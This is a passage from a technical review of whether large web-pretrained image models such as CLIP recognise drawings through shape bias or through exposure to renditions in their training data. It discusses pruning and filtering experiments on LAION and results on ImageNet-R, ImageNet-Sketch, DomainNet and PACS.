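If large pretrained networks do well on drawings because they rely on shape, they should have a high shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper offer some support for this, citing earlier studies which found that shape bias tends to rise with the amount of training data. One of those studies introduced ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. *DINOv3* lists it at 94.3% on ImageNet-R, higher than any of the encoders above, although the evaluation procedure was slightly different.

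But more data doesn't always raise shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper tested a ResNet-50 trained on 100 million extra Flickr images. Its shape bias was 0.21, the same as the ordinary ResNet-50's, and they report that it generally performed better.

This is a useful counterexample because the architecture is the same. However, Gavrikov and Keuper give no separate scores for this network on drawings, so it may have improved mainly on photographs. They also describe its training as self-supervised, but the paper they cite for it is about semi-supervised learning, which also uses some labelled images. The result shows that a larger training set can leave shape bias unchanged, but not that a network can make large gains on drawings without relying more on shape.

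A stronger preference for shape over texture also doesn't account for the size of the gains from web pretraining. The large caption-trained transformer that Wolff and colleagues tested had a shape bias of 0.60. One of Gavrikov and Keuper's adversarially trained ResNet-50s had a similar shape bias, 0.62, but recognised only 38.9% of renditions and 21.9% of sketches. The SIN network had a shape bias of 0.81 and recognised 40.2% of renditions and 30.1% of sketches. OpenCLIP, another large transformer trained on captioned web images, recognised more than twice as many of both as the SIN network.

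The gains from broader pretraining could still come from a better ability to recognise shape. On Doshi and colleagues' visual anagrams, training on stylized images barely helped, while the best networks with broader pretraining came close to human performance. Anagram performance fits the drawing results much better than shape bias does, because web pretraining produces large gains on both anagrams and drawings, while stylized training produces small gains or none.

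Familiarity may be a confounder here too. The anagrams look like paintings, and the web images used to train a network probably include many paintings of wolves and elephants. Anagrams made from photographic textures would reduce the network's advantage.

The encoders compared in *DINOv3* would be a good further test of the shape explanation. Their accuracies differ by less than five points on photographs but by almost 25 on ImageNet-R. If reliance on shape explains the larger gap, shape bias or the anagram score should predict which encoders do best on drawings. A weak correlation would count against the explanation, but a strong one wouldn't prove it, because the encoders also differ in size and training data.

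### Shape-oriented training on top of broad pretraining

Shape-oriented training might still help a network with broad pretraining. Hendrycks and colleagues tested Instagram pretraining and their augmentations on the same ResNeXt-101 but didn't combine them.

DeepAugment and AugMix together removed 16.7% of the errors on ImageNet-R for both ResNet-50 and the larger ResNeXt-101. If they removed the same share of errors for the network pretrained on Instagram images, its error rate would fall from 24.2% to about 20%. This is a rough guess, and the real gain could easily be smaller, because the pretraining may already have fixed the mistakes that augmentation would fix.

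*Interpreting CLIP* found that further training on ImageNet made a robust zero-shot model less robust, though still much more robust than ordinary ImageNet networks. Further training on Stylized-ImageNet or other altered photographs could have the same effect, since those images come from the same narrow collection. A fair experiment would train one copy of the encoder on altered photographs and another on unaltered ones for equally long, then compare both with the original.

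A version that needs less compute would leave the encoder frozen and change only the images used to train the linear probe. Hermann and colleagues showed that even ordinary ImageNet networks contain shape information that they don't use in their final answers. If a probe trained on stylized photographs recognised more sketches than one trained on ordinary photographs, that would show that modern encoders also contain unused shape information.

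## Do broadly pretrained models generalize to drawings, or have they seen them in training?

Models pretrained on web images have usually seen millions of drawings, and most of their advantage on drawings seems to depend on this. Removing the training images that most resemble the test drawings lowers CLIP's accuracy on them by only five or six points. But when researchers trained CLIP on web photographs alone, its average accuracy on renditions fell by almost half. By a rough estimate, that makes it about as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and less accurate than one trained with the best augmentations.

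### What a model may have seen

When Hendrycks and colleagues reported the Instagram-pretrained network's results on ImageNet-R, they noted that Instagram, unlike ImageNet, has many renditions. They couldn't tell whether ImageNet-R was out of distribution for that network without examining its training images.

Suppose a test set contains a sketch of a dog. If the training data includes a copy of that sketch, the model could have memorized it. If the data includes only other sketches of dogs, the test is an ordinary one, like testing on new photographs after training on photographs. If it includes sketches of cats and photographs of dogs but no sketches of dogs, the model has to combine what it learned about sketches with what it learned about dogs, which researchers call compositional generalization. The test is hardest for a model trained on no drawings, which is roughly the case for a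 network trained only on ImageNet.

Whether a model generalizes to drawings or has seen them in training matters for predicting how well it will recognise drawings in an unfamiliar style, and for judging whether broad pretraining teaches a network to use shape. The distinction may not matter to someone who just wants to sort drawings.

### Images, captions and training method

CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in its training images, the number of those images, its use of captions and its contrastive loss. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested separately whether each difference explains CLIP's large gains in robustness, and ruled out the size of the training set, the captions and the loss.

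Fang and colleagues compared models trained on two captioned image sets, ImageNet-Captions (the set of ImageNet photographs with text described earlier) and YFCC (a collection from Flickr). Switching from ImageNet-Captions to YFCC substantially changed the models' robustness. They conclude that robustness depends mainly on the choice of training images and that the other factors matter little or not at all.

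*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called it an open question which of CLIP's differences accounts for its robustness. Even if the images are responsible, the earlier result doesn't show what about them helps, which could be a greater variety of photographs or the inclusion of drawings.

### Removing the closest matches

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues looked for the test images in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP. They found near-copies of 1,553 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch (3.1%) and 297 of the 30,000 in ImageNet-R (1.0%).

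These copies can't directly explain much of CLIP's score. CLIP recognised up to 69% of the sketches that had copies in the training data, and missing all of them would lower its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by only about two points. It also recognised 35% of the sketches that were least like anything in LAION.

The main experiment therefore removed close matches as well as copies. To measure how similar two images are, it compared the outputs $u_a$ and $u_b$ that an existing CLIP model gives for them:

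$$s(a,b) = \frac{u_a\cdot u_b}{\lVert u_a\rVert\,\lVert u_b\rVert}$$

For each test image $t$, the researchers found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set. They then removed every web image $x$ that was more similar to $t$ than that picture was:

$$s(t,x) > \max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)$$

If the closest ImageNet picture to a test sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.70, pruning removes a web sketch with a similarity of 0.75 but keeps one at 0.68. Afterwards, no test image has a closer match in the web data than in ImageNet.

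The starting point was LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without most of its internal duplicates, plus ImageNet's own training images. The researchers trained a CLIP model from scratch on each pruned set:

| Close matches removed | Images removed | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 68.7% | 72.9% | 50.2% |
| To ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 69.4% | 44.8% |
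| To ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 69.5% | 46.9% |
| To six ImageNet test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 67.9% | 44.1% |

On the usual trend for ImageNet networks, a model that classifies 68.3% of the photographs correctly should recognise about 14% of the sketches. The model in the second row recognised 44.8%, so it was still about 30 points above the trend. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches between training and test images are one factor in CLIP's performance but not the main one.

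Sketch-like training images still seem to matter a lot. In a side experiment, the researchers removed the half of LAION-200M that was least similar to ImageNet-Sketch. Accuracy on sketches rose slightly, from 48.6% to 50.2%, so the removed images had apparently contributed nothing to the score.

### Removing almost all renditions

In their 2024 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues cleaned the drawing test sets and applied the same idea to training data. They tried to separate all of LAION-200M into photographs and renditions, rather than looking for matches to particular test images.

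They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, using the texture rule described earlier. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these, used 3,000 as a validation set to choose settings and kept 3,000 for testing. Each classifier accepted only images above a confidence threshold, which they set so that 98% of the images it accepted from the validation set were correctly classified.

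On the test images, 95% of the pictures that the photograph filter accepted were natural, and 98% of those that the rendition filter accepted were renditions. The filters are this precise because they reject doubtful images, so they found only 44% of the natural images and 41% of the renditions. From 200 million images, they selected 57 million photographs (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition), and the study left out the rest.

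LAION-Natural therefore still contains some drawings. An error rate of 5% would mean almost three million wrongly accepted images. The real number of drawings is probably lower, because natural images are more common in LAION than in the test set, where they made up only a third, and because some of the errors will be ambiguous pictures. The texture rule may also have let in photographs of plush toys and embroidery, which count as renditions in ImageNet-R. Any remaining drawings would raise the model's score, so the experiment may understate how much CLIP depends on them.

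The labels are reasonably reliable. One person labelled all 19,000 images, but when two others relabelled the 3,000 test images, the majority agreed with the original label 93% of the time.

The researchers then trained CLIP models on four sets of 57 million images. The scores below are averages over five sets of photographs and seven sets of renditions. The renditions come from ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and DomainNet, a collection of 345 classes in six styles:

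| Training images | Photographs | Renditions | Renditions, cleaned test sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 40.8% |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 36.9% | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| Random images from LAION-200M | 37.6% | 40.7% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions raised the score on renditions by 18.5 points without lowering the score on photographs. This comparison is more informative than the one with random web images, which also include many ambiguous pictures that LAION-Natural excludes. The mixed sets exclude ambiguous pictures too, so the absence of such pictures can't explain the photograph-only model's low score.

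The main weakness is that the filters don't account for what the pictures show. LAION-Rendition may contain more pictures of some classes than LAION-Natural does, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't correct for this. Some of the gain could come from better coverage of those classes, although accuracy on photographs barely changed.

The drop was also similar at every training set size tested, from 4 million to 57 million images. On most of the cleaned rendition sets, the photograph-only model was about 40% as accurate as a model trained on the same number of random web images. This makes it less likely that more photographs would solve the problem, but 57 million is far fewer than the two billion images used to train the OpenCLIP model described earlier.

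Training on photographs also helps models recognise renditions, but much less efficiently than training on renditions. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer added renditions to reach the same accuracy on them. The best mixture is unclear, because the recommended range is one to three photographs per rendition in the paper's text but one to three renditions per photograph in a figure caption. An even split falls within both ranges.

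### Why the two experiments disagree

Pruning close matches left most of the drawings in place. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their filters on the pruned training set from the 2023 experiment and found that at least 6.4% of it was still renditions, compared with 7.9% before pruning. The remaining renditions number more than 11 million, roughly three-quarters of the clear renditions in LAION-200M.

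After pruning against ImageNet-Sketch, no test sketch had a closer match among the remaining web images than in ImageNet, but many of those web images were still fairly close to the test sketches. About 8.9 million had a similarity to a test sketch above 90% of the cut-off, compared with about 131,000 images in ImageNet. The 8.9 million could include sketches of dogs that looked different enough from a test sketch of a dog to avoid being pruned, as well as sketches of other animals.

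The pruning experiment shows that CLIP doesn't need copies or very close matches of the test images in its training data. It can't show that CLIP generalises to drawings from photographs alone, because the pruned training data still contained millions of drawings. The filtering experiment tests that directly, and CLIP did badly.

### Can drawings of other classes help?

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) controlled which classes appeared in which style. They trained small CLIP models on photographs of every class, mostly from ImageNet-Captions, and added different combinations of drawings from DomainNet. They kept the training sets at comparable sizes and tested every model on sketches of the same classes.

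The models had to choose among all the DomainNet classes. Some of the added sketches showed classes on that list, though not the ones in the test images. Others came from ImageNet-Sketch and showed classes that weren't on the list at all:

| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on test sketches |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other classes on the list | 19.2% |
| Sketches of classes not on the list | 27.1% |
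| Other styles, all classes | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of other classes on the list | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of classes not on the list | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

(The other styles are clip art, infographics, paintings and quick doodles.)

The third row is the cleanest test of whether drawings of other classes help. The model was trained on no drawings of the tested classes in any style, yet it scored 7.6 points higher than the model trained only on photographs. That gain is almost a third of the difference between the first and last rows.

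Sketches of other classes on the list didn't help. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned the shortcut of treating every sketch as one of the classes sketched in its training data. If that data includes sketches of cats but not dogs, the model may label a sketched dog a cat. It can't make that mistake when "cat" isn't an available answer.

Paintings and clip art of the tested classes also helped, raising accuracy on sketches to 30.1% without any sketches from DomainNet. Together with sketches of classes not on the list, they closed 70% of the gap to the last row. Kempf and colleagues argue that such generalization could explain why CLIP did so well after pruning, though they note that other causes are possible. Their results held for other image encoders and for up to about 10 million training images, but they lacked the computing power to repeat the experiment at LAION's scale.

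They also found that captions may matter more than Fang and colleagues' conclusion suggests. Ordinary classifiers also improved when the training images covered more styles, but remained consistently less accurate than CLIP.

The doodles show how limited this generalization can be. After training on doodles of some classes, a model recognised 50.7% of new doodles from those classes but only 1.7% of doodles from the others, even though it had seen the other classes in photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches. Removing style names such as "quickdraw" from the captions didn't help, and accuracy on the other classes was 0.7%.

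Kempf and colleagues traced which internal units contributed most to the model's answers. Doodles shared fewer of these units with other styles than those styles shared with each other. The model had apparently learned a partly separate way of recognising doodles, which didn't help with classes it hadn't seen as doodles. If training on many kinds of drawing had taught it to use shape in general, it should have recognised those classes better, although doodles also distort shapes more than most drawings do.

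### PACS images that pretraining covers poorly

The studies above change the training data. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the test images by how similar a CLIP model's output for each image is to its output for the correct class name. The model was pretrained on LAION-400M.

They called images with a similarity above 0.21 "in-pretraining" and those between 0.15 and 0.21 "out-of-pretraining". They discarded images below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and above 0.4, which often had the name of the object written in them. They then trained the model further on PACS under the leave-one-out protocol and averaged over the four test domains:

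| Model | Above 0.21 | 0.15 to 0.21 | All PACS images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, no further training | 98.5% | 81.4% | 97.0% |
| Ordinary further training | 87.1% | 76.9% | 85.2% |
| MIRO and MPA | 98.1% | 87.8% | 97.2% |
| Further training that includes the test domain | 97.8% | 92.9% | 97.2% |

MIRO keeps the network's internal outputs close to those of the pretrained model, and MPA averages the network's weights over the course of training. Together they avoid the 12-point loss from ordinary further training, but they gain almost nothing over CLIP on PACS as a whole, where CLIP already had little room to improve.

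The names of the two groups are misleading because the score measures how strongly the model already connects an image with the right word, regardless of whether that image, or anything like it, was in the training data. CLIP classifies images by the same kind of similarity, so low-scoring images are largely the ones we would expect it to get wrong.

Teterwak and colleagues checked the training data separately by finding the LAION image most similar to each test image. How similar that image was only weakly predicted accuracy after further training, while the test image's similarity to its class name predicted it well. So a similar training image isn't enough if the model never learned to connect it with the right label. This is compatible with the filtering experiment, in which adding millions of renditions gave the model many chances to learn such connections. The PACS figures also include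 photographs, so they don't show how well CLIP handles the poorly covered drawings.

### What remains without drawings

The filtering experiment gives a rough estimate of what web pretraining would add if the data contained no drawings. The photograph-only model was 54% as accurate as the model trained on random web images on the original rendition sets, and about 40% as accurate on most of the cleaned ones. Kempf and colleagues' much smaller experiment gives a similar ratio of 44% (19.5% against 44.3%).

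CLIP trained on LAION-200M, without ImageNet's photographs added, scores 72.6% on ImageNet-R and 48.6% on ImageNet-Sketch. Keeping 40% to 54% of that would give the following:

| Model | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ordinary ImageNet training | 36.2% | 24.1% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 46.8% | 32.6% |
| CLIP, LAION-200M | 72.6% | 48.6% |
| CLIP, close matches removed | 67.3% | 42.0% |
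| CLIP, renditions removed (estimate) | 29% to 39% | 19% to 26% |

With close matches removed from the training data, CLIP is still 31 points ahead of the ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R and 18 points ahead on sketches. That is two to three times the gain from DeepAugment and AugMix. With all renditions removed, CLIP would lead by at most about three points and could fall behind the ResNet-50. DeepAugment and AugMix would then be the better choice for drawings.

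This estimate assumes that an average over seven test sets applies to these two, and that it holds for a training set several times larger. It also compares different kinds of network. CLIP classifies 62% of ImageNet's photographs correctly, compared with 76% for the ResNet-50, so a tie on drawings would mean that CLIP loses less accuracy than the ResNet-50 between photographs and drawings. That fits Mayilvahanan and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP generalizes slightly to renditions, but much less than researchers had assumed.

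None of these experiments filtered the Instagram images, so it is unknown how much of that network's 33-point gain on ImageNet-R came from training on renditions. The same uncertainty applies to DINOv2, and therefore to the networks trained to imitate it.

Shape-oriented training might also make up for some of the missing drawings. Researchers could test this by training one CLIP model on the unaltered LAION-Natural photographs and another on the same photographs with DeepAugment and AugMix. The comparison would show whether altered photographs can recover much of the 18.5 points that 13 million real renditions added.
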